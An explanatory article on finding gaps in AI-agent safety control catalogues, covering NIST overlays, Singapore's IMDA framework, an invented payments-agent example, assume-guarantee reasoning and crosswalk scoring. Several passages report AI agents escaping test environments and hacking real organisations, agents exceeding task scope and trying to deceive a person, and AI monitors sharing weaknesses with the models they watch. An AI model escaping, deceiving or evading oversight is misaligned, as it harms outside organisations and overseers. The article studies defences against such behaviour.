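# Checking AI safety control catalogues for gaps between threats and safeguards

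## What is a control catalogue, and what counts as a gap in it?

A control catalogue is a published list of safeguards that a government or a standards body wants organisations to have in place. It usually has sections, such as access, monitoring and incident response, and an organisation that adopts it usually gives each section to a different team. Government departments, banks and hospitals have used such lists for decades to protect their computers. More recently, a few governments have started writing new catalogues, or adapting old ones, for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan a task and then carry it out, for instance by changing a database or paying a bill.

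Checking a catalogue for gaps means asking whether something could still go badly wrong at an organisation that did everything on the list. An auditor usually asks whether the organisation did everything on the list. Security specialists and safety engineers have several tools for finding gaps. A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one list, such as known threats, to the items of another, such as controls. A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of causes behind it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a search for hazards in the commands and feedback that pass between the parts of a system. All of these tools depend on a few words that most people use more or less interchangeably.

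### Loss, hazard, threat and control

A nursery school will do as an everyday example.

A *loss* is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept. For the nursery, one loss is that a car hits a child.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. A three-year-old alone on the pavement is a hazard. Usually the child is unharmed, because the road is quiet or a neighbour brings them back. But the nursery can't control the traffic and has considerable control over who leaves the building, so it makes sense to design the safeguards to prevent the hazard rather than the loss.

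A *threat* is a way a hazard could come about. Security people tend to use the word only for attackers, but in work on AI agents it also needs to cover faults and the agent's own mistakes. At the nursery, one threat is that a delivery driver might prop the front door open.

A *control* is a safeguard that a standard requires or recommends, such as a spring that pulls a nursery's front door shut. A *control catalogue* is a list of controls, such as the one inspectors use for nurseries, with sections on the building, staffing, food, and who may collect a child.

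Many threats can normally lead to the same hazard. The spring on the door protects against most careless visitors, but not against a tall four-year-old who has worked out the handle. So a catalogue can contain a good control for one threat and still leave the hazard uncovered. An *uncovered hazard* is one that would remain even if everybody carried out every control in the catalogue exactly as written.

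### NIST SP 800-53 and its overlays for agents

The standard example of a control catalogue is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A group called the Joint Task Force wrote it to address a wide range of threats, including hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters, structural failures and foreign intelligence services. US federal agencies must apply the catalogue to most of their information systems. It is generally optional for private companies unless a government contract requires it.

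The controls are grouped into families, each with a two-letter code. For example, AC is access control, CM is configuration management, and IR is incident response. Each control in a family has a number. AC-06 is "Least Privilege" (give every user and program only the access it needs), and CM-03 is "Configuration Change Control". Many controls contain blanks, often for a frequency or a time limit, which each organisation fills in. NIST calls these blanks organization-defined parameters.

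NIST wrote all this for information systems in general, and its staff are preparing *overlays* to adapt it to AI. They select the relevant controls from the catalogue, change the wording where AI raises a new problem, add guidance, and sometimes fill in blanks left in the controls. The overlays are a voluntary starting point, and organisations can use as much or as little of them as they like.

The work began in August 2025 with a concept paper. NIST now presents it on a project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026. The title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" for the same systems. NIST plans overlays for five use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and the developers of AI. NIST's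 *COSAiS Use Cases* defines an agent system as one that decides and acts with limited human supervision to pursue complex goals, and a multi-agent system as one in which several agents do so together.

Neither agent overlay existed in October 2026, even as a draft, and neither seems to have appeared since. In an annotated outline for a workshop that January, NIST (2026) proposed a general volume followed by four volumes of overlays, the last covering both single-agent and multi-agent systems. Drafts of the first two volumes were due by the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June, and the whole series was to be final in 2027, "pending available resources". The project looks late, since in October the only overlay text on its page was still the January outline for predictive AI.

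NIST's outline suggests what an agent overlay will look like. Each entry lists the control's number and name, the stage of the AI system's life at which it applies, any assumptions, the changes to the standard wording, and the attack the control is meant to counter.

NIST assumes that the organisation has already put in place the "moderate baseline", the set of SP 800-53 controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. An overlay may therefore contain an add-on to a control without the control itself. Someone who reads only the overlay will find gaps that the baseline already fills, so a gap check should cover both. The assumption does not hold if the organisation never implemented the baseline, and NIST has asked reviewers whether it is sensible.

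The other choice is where to start. NIST's staff start from the 2025 edition of their own taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and match the attacks to controls. A list of attacks has no entry for an agent's own errors, such as paying the wrong supplier after misreading an invoice, so the general controls in the baseline would have to catch those. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which now focuses on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The agent overlay will presumably draw on that edition, in which case nobody can yet say exactly which threats it will address.

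### Singapore's framework

Singapore has moved faster, with a looser document. At Davos on 22 January 2026, the government launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state body. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to the digital ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the law publisher Conventus Law points out in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

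IMDA divides its advice into four "dimensions":

- assess and bound the risks upfront, by choosing suitable tasks and limiting what the agent can reach
- make humans meaningfully accountable, with a person approving significant steps such as payments
- implement technical controls and processes, from design through testing to monitoring
- enable end-user responsibility, mostly through information and training

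The IMDA framework is written as prose, with company case studies in between, and its recommendations are not numbered. The count of 18 risks and 94 controls sometimes cited with it comes from a vendor's breakdown, LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The 94 appears to count every pairing of a risk with a control. Human approval at significant checkpoints, for example, appears under at least six risks. The first 14 risks account for 77 of the 94 entries, and those 77 entries have only 42 distinct labels. This is a reasonable way to lay out a table, but the total does not measure how much IMDA recommends, let alone how much of the danger its recommendations cover.

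IMDA illustrates how a company might divide the work, though it expects companies to differ. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and set the escalation process. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set the basic guardrails, run mock attacks and respond to incidents. Users report problems. Under this fairly natural division, an alert starts with one team, needs action from another, and follows an escalation process set by a third group. IMDA warns in general terms that involving several parties can diffuse accountability, and it advises companies to decide in advance what should happen for each type of alert.

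### Five defects

There are at least five different ways for a catalogue to leave a hazard uncovered, and they call for different repairs.

Sometimes a catalogue has no control for a threat. IMDA's list of changes in version 1.5 includes recommendations on change management, which means reviewing alterations to an agent before they take effect. IMDA explains that a small modification can have outsized effects in a complex system. A company relying on the January text would have had to think of this itself. The fix is to add the missing control, which IMDA did within four months.

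A control can also exist but be too weak for the hazard. IMDA distinguishes between instructing an agent not to use a tool and configuring the system so that the agent cannot call it. It prefers the latter for risky actions, since an agent can "forget" an instruction and an attacker can get round one. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses the stronger kind of control on the agent that runs its monthly payroll. The human resources director authorises a single payroll cycle, with a ceiling on the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits. Whether a control is too weak depends on the hazard, so a written instruction may be enough for an agent that summarises meetings.

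Other controls are too vague to check. IMDA writes that "some degree of human review should be incorporated" into the handling of alerts, in proportion to the risk. An auditor could not fail a company on that, because even a brief look at one alert a month would meet the requirement. IMDA is writing for every industry, though, and could hardly pick a number that suited both a bank and a recruitment agency. One solution is NIST's fill-in blanks, which specify what the organisation must decide but leave the decision to the organisation. A catalogue with unfilled blanks cannot be fully checked for gaps, so somebody has to check the completed version, with the organisation's own figures in it.

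A control's scope may not cover the whole hazard. For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices are arranged in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The document defines an incident as a significant "uninstructed" action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys a command that a criminal has hidden in a web page.

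This is probably deliberate. NIST, NSA and CISA build on existing cybersecurity guidance, which already deals with criminals, and a limit on scope does no harm if another rule covers what is left out. NIST's staff take the reverse approach with the overlays, starting from attacks. An organisation that used both might be well covered, but one that relied on either alone would have a gap that it would not find by reading any single control.

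The remaining defect is the *hand-off gap*, a hazard that several sections each address in part but none addresses as a whole. In the nursery example, the inspectors' list requires the playroom assistant to watch every child in the playroom and the garden assistant to watch every child in the garden. Both rules are clear, strict and easy to check, but neither covers the corridor between the playroom and the garden, so a child could walk from there to the front door unwatched.

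Hand-off gaps are harder to spot than other gaps. Someone who reads a catalogue one control at a time has a decent chance of noticing a control that is weak, vague or oddly narrow, but could study the playroom rule and the garden rule at length and find nothing wrong with either. The playroom assistant knows the playroom rule best, but has done everything it requires and so has little reason to suspect a gap.

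All five are faults in the catalogue's text. A good control carried out badly is a separate problem. If the caretaker unscrews the spring on the front door because it bangs, that creates a real hazard, but the remedy is to put the spring back, not to rewrite the list. The catalogue has a gap if the child could still have reached the pavement when everyone had done exactly what the text required.

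In practice the line can be hard to draw, most of all for human approval. IMDA worries that people will come to trust a system and approve its requests without checking them, and it suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to decide. A reviewer might, for example, approve every payment within two seconds. If the standard requires only that a person approve each payment, the reviewer has complied and the control is too weak. If it requires the reviewer to compare the invoice with the purchase order, the reviewer has broken the rule and the control may be sound. Whether the same behaviour shows a weak control or a broken rule depends on the standard's exact wording, so the people who wrote the standard and the people who applied it will probably blame each other.

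### An invented example: the payments agent

The firm, the agent and the standard in this example are all invented.

A wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice as it arrives by email, matches it to an order, and instructs the bank. It makes 4 payments a minute, or about 1,900 in an eight-hour day, and most are small. The firm follows a standard with six sections. Each section has a different owner and, for simplicity, a single requirement.

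| Section | Owner | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Access | IT department | The agent's credentials expire within 60 minutes of issue. |
| Tool permissions | Software engineers | The agent can use only the tools on an approved list, and can pay only suppliers in the firm's register. |
| Human approval | Accounts staff | A person approves any payment above £10,000 before it goes out. |
| Monitoring | Product team | An alert goes out within 10 minutes of the first wrong payment. |
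| Incident response | Cybersecurity team | The team responds within 30 minutes of an alert. |
| Change management | Release manager | Staff test and record every change to the agent before it goes live. |

Nothing in the table is unusual. IMDA recommends time-limited authorisations, minimal access to tools, human approval of payments, monitoring with alerts, and review of changes, and it makes cybersecurity teams responsible for responding to incidents. It does not set limits in minutes. The limits in the table are invented too, though they are the kind of figure a firm would write into one of NIST's blanks.

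A wrong payment is one that goes to the wrong party, is for the wrong amount, or is sent twice. The firm can bear 80 of them in a single episode, since the bank will recall some and reserves will cover the others, so the loss is more than 80 wrong payments in one episode. The hazard is that the agent is sending wrong payments and nobody has stopped it. Many threats could cause this hazard, such as a forged invoice with a criminal's account number under a real supplier's name, a fault in the software that matches invoices to orders, or an agent that starts reading the invoice total from the wrong line.

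Once a year an auditor visits the six owners in turn, and checks each one's requirement against that owner's records.

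## How can every section be met and a hazard still be uncovered?

Even if the auditor finds that all six owners met their requirements every day of the year, the wholesaler may still be exposed to a long run of wrong payments. Most of the requirements are effective only if some other condition also holds, and an auditor who checks the owners one at a time never finds out who is responsible for that condition. For example, the cybersecurity team may be ready to respond within 30 minutes of any alert, but this doesn't help if no alert arrives.

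### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists had a similar problem around 1980 with programs made up of many parts running at the same time. Proving that a whole program worked was too hard to do at once, so they wanted to check each part separately. But what a part did depended on the messages it got from the others. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy gave each part a specification of what it may assume about incoming messages and what it must guarantee about outgoing ones. This approach is now called *assume-guarantee reasoning*.

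Amir Pnueli's *In Transition from Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985) has a compact notation for it:

⟨A⟩ S ⟨G⟩

This means that if assumption A holds, part S ensures guarantee G. If A fails, S can do anything at all without breaking its specification. Two such statements join up when one part guarantees exactly what the next part assumes:

If ⟨A⟩ S₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ S₂ ⟨C⟩, then ⟨A⟩ S₁ with S₂ ⟨C⟩.

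S₁ guarantees B, so B no longer has to be assumed. A is still an assumption, so somebody has to guarantee it, and so on backwards until the only assumptions left are ones everyone accepts, such as that the bank's computers are working.

In a control catalogue the parts are the sections. There is a gap wherever a section needs an assumption that no section guarantees. There is also a gap if the last guarantee in the chain is too weak to prevent the hazard. Here are the three sections of the wholesaler's standard that should stop a run of wrong payments, counting in minutes from the first one:

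| Section | Assumption | Guarantee | Who guarantees the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The firm's data show that the payment is wrong. | An alert goes out by minute 10. | Nobody |
| Incident response | An alert goes out by minute 10. | The team responds by minute 40. | Product team |
| Access | The agent gets no new credential after minute 40. | The agent's last credential expires by minute 100. | Nobody |

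The standard contains only the guarantees, so whoever does the check has to work out the assumptions and may well miss some. The overlay entries NIST has outlined have a place for assumptions, which would make this easier.

Two of the assumptions in the table have no owner. If a criminal forges an invoice well enough, the firm's data will look normal until the real supplier asks for its money. Read literally, the ten-minute limit applies to that payment too, but no team could meet it, so the product team will presumably apply it only to errors that show up in the data.

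The missing owner for credentials is more worrying. An agent that works all day needs a new credential every hour, and the IT department's system issues one automatically. The cybersecurity team must respond to the alert, but the standard doesn't require it to stop the agent from getting new credentials. The team can meet the requirement by opening a case and starting to read invoices. Every owner in the table can therefore be in compliance while the agent keeps receiving credentials and making payments.

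### The 100 minutes

Suppose the firm closes that gap by agreeing that "respond" means blocking any new credential. Then a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, other suppliers who use the same accounting software do likewise, and the agent starts reading totals from the wrong line. In the worst case that the standard allows:

- at minute 0, the agent makes the first wrong payment
- at minute 10, the alert goes out
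- at minute 40, the cybersecurity team blocks new credentials, just after the agent has collected one
- at minute 100, that credential expires and the agent stops

At 4 payments a minute, the agent has made 400 payments, about a fifth of a day's work. The firm can bear 80 wrong payments, which the agent could make in 20 minutes. The other three sections do not help, because the suppliers are all in the register, most of the payments are under £10,000, and nobody has changed the agent.

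The requirement that would prevent the loss is a simple sum:

alert time + response time + expiry time ≤ 80 ÷ 4 = 20 minutes

The standard allows 10 minutes for the alert, 30 for the response and 60 for credentials to expire, a total of 100 minutes. No single owner could bring that total within the 20-minute limit. If the IT department made credentials expire instantly, the agent would still run for 40 minutes and make 160 payments. An instant response would leave 70 minutes, and an instant alert would leave 90. The three owners would have to agree on how to divide the 20 minutes, and the standard makes nobody responsible for getting them to do so.

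A better repair might be to have the alert suspend the agent automatically, without waiting for a person. The agent would then stop at minute 10, after 40 payments, and the other two limits could stay as they are. But every false alarm would halt the firm's payments, so somebody still needs the authority to decide.

The figure of 400 is a worst case, since teams usually beat their limits and an agent seldom gets everything wrong. If only one payment in five is wrong, 100 minutes produces 80 wrong payments, which is about the most the firm can tolerate. The standard therefore copes with a single forged invoice but fails against faults that spoil more than a fifth of the agent's work. It guarantees only the limits, so the firm can't count on a quicker response, for instance on an evening when two members of the cybersecurity team are off sick.

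### Duties that go round in a circle

Sums are not the only problem. Sometimes two owners each rely on the other for the same thing.

Suppose that a supplier writes to the wholesaler to say that it has changed banks. The software engineers keep the register of suppliers, and they enter the new account number because they take it that the accounts staff have checked it. The accounts staff, when they approve a large payment, compare the account number with the register, because they take it that the engineers only enter numbers that somebody has checked. The letter came from a criminal. In the notation:

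⟨accounts staff have checked the number⟩ Tool permissions ⟨the register is right⟩

⟨the register is right⟩ Human approval ⟨accounts staff have checked the number⟩

Both statements are true, but each applies only if the other's guarantee holds. Both would therefore still be true if the register were wrong and nobody had checked anything.

Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) explains when a circle like this is safe. In a simple example, two programs each hold a number that starts at 0. If each program must keep its number at 0 for as long as the other does, both numbers stay at 0, because neither program can be the first to change its number. But if each must eventually change its number to 1 provided the other does, both can stay at 0 forever without breaking a rule. Roughly speaking, circles are harmless for duties not to do something and dangerous for duties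 to act. Checking an account number is a duty to act, so someone must do it unconditionally, for example by ringing the supplier on its old telephone number.

### Safeguards that fail together

A catalogue may have two good controls against the same threat, but if both depend on the same thing, a single failure can disable them both.

The wholesaler's product team might monitor payments by having a language model reread each invoice and compare the total with the amount paid. If the same model runs the agent, it is likely to misread a confusing invoice the same way both times, in which case the two figures match and no alert goes out. Monitoring can also fail if it relies on the agent's own log of payments. If the log loses some entries, no alert goes out for those payments, and the cybersecurity team, which uses the same log to decide which payments to recall, will not find them either.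 The bank's statement would be a better source for at least one of the two teams.

AI companies have a version of this problem on a much larger scale. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because of the volume of data. The monitor can be a different model from the one under test, in which case it will probably make somewhat different mistakes. But the two models could still share a weakness, such as being open to the same trick, and a company that counts them as two independent safeguards would then overestimate its protection. A fault tree can help to work out the probabilities needed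 to judge the size of that error.

### People outside the organisation

The wholesaler set its limit of 80 wrong payments based on what it could bear itself. A small supplier might go bust over one. If the agent sends a month's money for a bakery to somebody else's account, the wholesaler is still well within its limit, but the bakery can't pay its staff. None of the six sections requires anybody to tell the bakery. The wholesaler considered only its own losses, so the six owners could close every gap that affects the wholesaler and still do nothing for people outside it.

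According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had gone beyond the scope of their task during testing and, unprompted, tried to deceive a real person. The safeguard that worked was a review by someone outside the institute. A human maintainer, who decided what went into a piece of software, spotted the malicious code and refused to approve it. A catalogue that covered only the institute's own staff and systems would have left out the maintainer, both as someone to protect and as someone to warn.

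### Approvals that go out of date

An approval is based on facts about the agent at the time. The wholesaler's accounts staff might have chosen their £10,000 threshold after a trial in which the agent made nearly all its mistakes on large invoices with many lines. Later, the release manager wants to move the agent to a newer model. Staff test the new model on 500 old invoices, find that it makes fewer mistakes than the old one, and record the change, as the standard requires. But the new model's mistakes are mostly on small credit notes, which no person sees.

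The change was an improvement on average, and the accounts staff still approve every payment above £10,000, but the reason for the threshold no longer applies. The firm can fix this by recording the facts each approval depends on and having the release manager reopen the approval when one of those facts changes. The list of facts has to be short, because a firm that reopened every approval at every update would do little else.

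All this assumes that the release manager knows about the update. Many firms rent their models, and if the supplier replaces a model without changing its name, there may be nothing for the release manager to test.

### Several companies, one agent

When different companies supply the model, the platform and the finished agent, different companies, not just different teams, handle the sections of a catalogue. Several industry bodies have drawn up *shared-responsibility schemes*, which set out who should do what. Cloud computing has had such schemes for years.

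The *AI Controls Matrix* is a control catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Its first version had 243 controls in 18 domains and indicated whether one party typically owned each control or several shared it, according to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*. The catalogue defines the main roles. A *model provider* develops, trains and distributes models. An *orchestrated service provider* supplies the platform that connects models to a company's systems and governs their use there. An *application provider* builds the product that people use. The Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* adds cloud service providers to the parties that share the controls, and Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) also lists the AI customer as a role in version 1.1.

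If the wholesaler's engineers built the payments agent on a rented platform, the wholesaler is an application provider, the platform company is an orchestrated service provider, and the lab that trained the model is the model provider. The matrix should help them avoid circular duties. If the wholesaler's standard had named one owner for checking new account numbers, the engineers and the accounts staff could not each have left the check to the other.

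Shared controls are more difficult. A company that sees a control marked "shared" knows that it has some of the work, but not which part, or what it can expect from the others and when. The Alliance publishes separate implementation and auditing guidelines for each role, and one would look there for the division of work. But each company works from its own guidelines, much as each team at the wholesaler works from its own row of the table, so somebody still has to compare the guidelines for a shared control and check that together they cover the whole control.

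Naming owners also does little about the 100-minute total, because each of the three limits already had an owner and only the total lacked one. The total is harder to control when several companies are involved, because the platform company may own the 60-minute credential under a contract that the wholesaler's cybersecurity team has never seen. Companies can also submit a self-assessment against the matrix to the Alliance's registry, so a wholesaler could collect good assessments from every supplier and still not know how long they would take together to stop the agent.

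The companies may not use the same scheme. The *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has five layers. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* presents the model provider as a new layer and calls it a consistent blind spot in earlier schemes. CoSAI puts cloud providers in its "AI platform" layer along with the services that give access to models, whereas the Alliance treats the cloud provider as a separate role. Either arrangement is sensible, but if a platform company follows one and its customer follows the other, a duty could easily go undone because each assigns it to somebody else.

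The US government regards the question as open. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work that came out of it, including clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users.

### The October 2026 practices for rogue agents

The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are a good test of this because the agencies wrote them after real hand-offs had gone wrong. Johnson recounts that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

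The practices cover the steps needed for a timely response but set no limit on the total time. NIST, NSA and CISA ask for mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" an agent's activity, and leave the organisation to decide what "rapidly" means. They also ask for a policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically, which is the same kind of repair as connecting the wholesaler's alert to its agent. Their most useful recommendation is to run drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. If the wholesaler timed such a drill from end to end, it would discover the 100-minute total in an afternoon.

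The agencies also considered that safeguards can fail together. They devote one practice to validating and securing the monitors, and want both humans and AI systems to test the controls before use. Johnson adds that the agencies warn against relying solely on AI to monitor AI, and want senior executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Giving an executive that power is about the closest the practices come to making someone responsible for the overall risk.

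The treatment of outsiders is more controversial. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece of 3 December, Parnes (2026) charges that the playbook "leaves victims dangerously exposed". Ariel Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, according to CPO Magazine. Mitiga sells tools for detecting and responding to attacks, including those that use AI. In the Mitiga video *Inside the Hugging Face Agentic Attack*, Parnes and two others walk through an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and score Mitiga against it. Parnes's company stands to gain if potential victims feel exposed, but it may also know better than most what victims lack, so the charge is worth checking against the text.

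NIST, NSA and CISA did consider victims. Their definition of an incident applies whether or not an outside party is affected, and they ask organisations to set up channels through which affected third parties can report incidents and send information. Practice 8 is called "Coordinate with Affected Parties", and the next two are about notifying the government and informing the public. Much of the rest, such as restricting an agent's access to networks, protects outsiders by confining the agent.

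The charge is stronger as a complaint that the practices give victims little to use themselves. They are written for the organisations that run the agents, not for a hospital that finds a stray agent on its servers. The agencies note that an agent could cause a cybersecurity incident at a third party, and the hospital could use NIST's general guide to such incidents, SP 800-61. The remaining question is whether that guide and the practices work together.

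The AI company can coordinate with the hospital only once it knows its agent has escaped, and the hospital can use the company's reporting channel only once it knows whose agent it has found. If the company's monitors miss the escape and the hospital can't trace the agent, neither will know to contact the other. The researchers' guesses about the number of escapes over the summer suggest that this is a real possibility. The practices are also voluntary, so the hospital can't count on the company having a reporting channel at all.

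Parnes is therefore right that victims are exposed, though less because of neglect in the ten practices than because victims have no matching set of their own. NIST lists an update to SP 800-61 as future work, and that would be a natural place to explain how to recognise a stray agent and whom to call about it.

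## What does a crosswalk show, and what does it miss?

A crosswalk would be the quickest way to start comparing the October practices with SP 800-61. Somebody would list the items of one document down the side of a spreadsheet and the items of the other along the top, then mark each matching pair. A row without a mark is a possible gap. The job takes little effort because it needs only the two documents, but whoever does it doesn't have to consider how the safeguards work together.

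### Two kinds of table

A control-to-control crosswalk matches the safeguards in one set to those in another. NIST publishes one between SP 800-53 and its Cybersecurity Framework, a shorter list of security outcomes. A company that meets one standard can use a crosswalk to see how much of the other it meets. The crosswalk can't reveal a safeguard that both standards lack. For example, if two councils' inspection lists for nurseries both omit the corridor, every item on one list may match an item on the other even though a child could still walk out through the corridor.

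A threat-to-control crosswalk is a table that matches the ways things can go wrong to the safeguards against them. An empty row means the catalogue has no safeguard against a known threat. But the crosswalk can only reveal gaps for the threats it lists. A list of attacks, like the one behind NIST's overlays, has no row for an agent's own mistakes, so a crosswalk built on it can't show whether safeguards against those mistakes are missing.

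### How to build one

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the two lists and the level of detail.
2. Write down what counts as a match.
3. Judge each pair.
4. Compare the judges' answers and settle the disagreements.
5. Read off the empty rows, and the empty columns too. A control that matches no threat may be unnecessary, or the list of threats may be too short.

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) point out in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477) that the level of detail determines how much work a crosswalk takes. Matching ten threats to the 20 control families in SP 800-53 takes 200 judgements, while matching them to a catalogue's 1,000 most detailed items would take 10,000. Matching threats to families is quicker but less useful, because almost any threat to a computer has something to do with the "access control"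 family.

People often skip the second step. Scarfone and colleagues complain that many existing tables link two items without indicating how they are related. For example, a table might link another standard's "Identity Governance" control to AC-2, "Account Management", in SP 800-53. The reader can't tell whether the two are equivalent, overlap, or whether an organisation needs one before it can do the other.

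Their advice can mislead someone looking for gaps, though. They recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a table full of tenuous ones isn't useful. That makes sense for a reader who wants to find the right page of another standard. But an empty row in such a table may mean only that the matches were weak, so someone checking for gaps needs to know how the makers decided which matches to record.

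For the third step, a language model can now draft a full table in minutes, but there is no answer key to check it against. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* suggests treating the model as one judge among several and measuring how well the judges agree on a sample of perhaps 20 to 30 controls, chosen to cover both rare and common categories. It also recommends an automatic check for categories the model has made up.

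The measure of agreement is *kappa*, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Judges of a crosswalk often agree by chance because most pairs obviously don't match. Suppose two judges each mark 10 of 100 pairs as matches, but only 4 of those pairs are the same. They also agree on 84 non-matches, so they agree 88% of the time, which sounds excellent. But two people marking 10 pairs each at random would agree 82% of the time on average. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which is poor. The judges disagreed on 12 of the 16 pairs that at least one of them marked as a match.

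A low kappa usually means the judges have different ideas of what counts as a match. Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a sample before anyone fills in the whole table, and writing down the reason for each match. A high kappa is only moderately reassuring, since two judges can make the same mistake.

### Kinds of match

IR 8477 offers several ways to describe how two controls match. The most precise uses five relationships from set theory. Control A can be *equal* to control B, a *subset* of it (B contains everything in A and more), or a *superset* of it (A contains everything in B and more). A *intersects with* B if they overlap and each has something the other lacks. If they share nothing, they have *no relationship*.

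How two controls relate can depend on what the judge compares. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has an item on managing the identities of "authorized devices, users and processes", and its Privacy Framework has nearly the same sentence with "individuals" instead of "users". The two items intersect when compared word for word, but they are equal in meaning if both documents mean the same people. Scarfone and colleagues therefore ask the judge to record whether each comparison is of the wording, the meaning, or the results of carrying out the control; the results matter most for a gap check.

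"Intersects with" is the least informative of the four kinds of match, because two controls that intersect might share nearly everything or a single detail. This becomes a problem when people join tables together. Many standards have a crosswalk to SP 800-53, so people can use it to compare two of those standards. But if control A intersects with an item in SP 800-53, and that item intersects with control C, A and C may still have nothing in common, since each may overlap with a different part of the item.

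It may not. Suppose three nursery standards each have one control on the premises, made up of numbered duties:

- A = {1, 2}: sign visitors in, lock the front door
- B = {2, 3}: lock the front door, lock the garden gate
- C = {3, 4}: lock the garden gate, fence the pond

Suppose nursery safety rule A covers the front door, B covers the front door and the gate, and C covers the gate and the pond. A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, but A and C have nothing in common. A nursery that followed A and assumed this also satisfied C would have an open gate and an unfenced pond. Two overlaps in a row therefore don't establish any relationship between the first rule and the third. But if A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, as long as the judges compared the same thing both times. A plain table of ticks doesn't distinguish overlaps from other relationships.

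Counting the controls matched to a threat can overstate how well the threat is covered. If a threat has four parts and two controls address the same part, its crosswalk row has two ticks, but three parts are uncovered.

These relationships suit control-to-control tables, but Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't provide for mapping a technology's components to threats and countermeasures. It is unclear what it would mean for a threat to be a subset of a control. The Secure Controls Framework, a large catalogue that combines requirements from many others, still uses the set-theory style for weaknesses. It pairs flaws in a web application's access control with a monitoring tool. Such a tool might detect a customer reading someone else's account, but it would not prevent it. A judge could fairly mark this pair as related, but a company with only the monitoring tool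 would still have the flaw.

### The coverage score

People who build threat-to-control tables often want a single number at the end. One way to get it is to grade the catalogue on each threat, for example from 0 (nothing) through 1 (a mention) and 2 (usable guidance) to 3 (specific, checkable requirements). The *coverage score* is then the share of threats on which the catalogue reaches some chosen grade:

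coverage = threats graded at or above the threshold ÷ all threats listed

Suppose the grades for ten threats are 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

| Grade required | Threats that reach it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 7 | 70% |
| 3 | 2 | 20% |

All three rows describe the same catalogue, so a consultant could honestly report 100% coverage to sell it or 20% to sell a replacement. Anyone who publishes a coverage score should also give the threshold, and preferably the individual grades, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

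The list of threats also affects the score. Splitting one well-covered threat into five variants brings the list to 14 threats, of which 11 reach grade 2, and raises coverage from 70% to 79% without any change to the catalogue. The score counts every threat equally, so a missing safeguard against a misspelt supplier name lowers it as much as a missing safeguard against theft of the whole account.

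Coverage scores are still useful for comparing two versions of one catalogue when the threats, threshold and judges stay the same. Published scores for real frameworks are harder to compare because each research team made its own choices on these points.

### One risk in the OWASP crosswalk

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, maintains probably the most ambitious crosswalk from AI threats to controls. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). One of the lists covers the ten main risks of AI agents, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced that list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as the work of hundreds of contributors.

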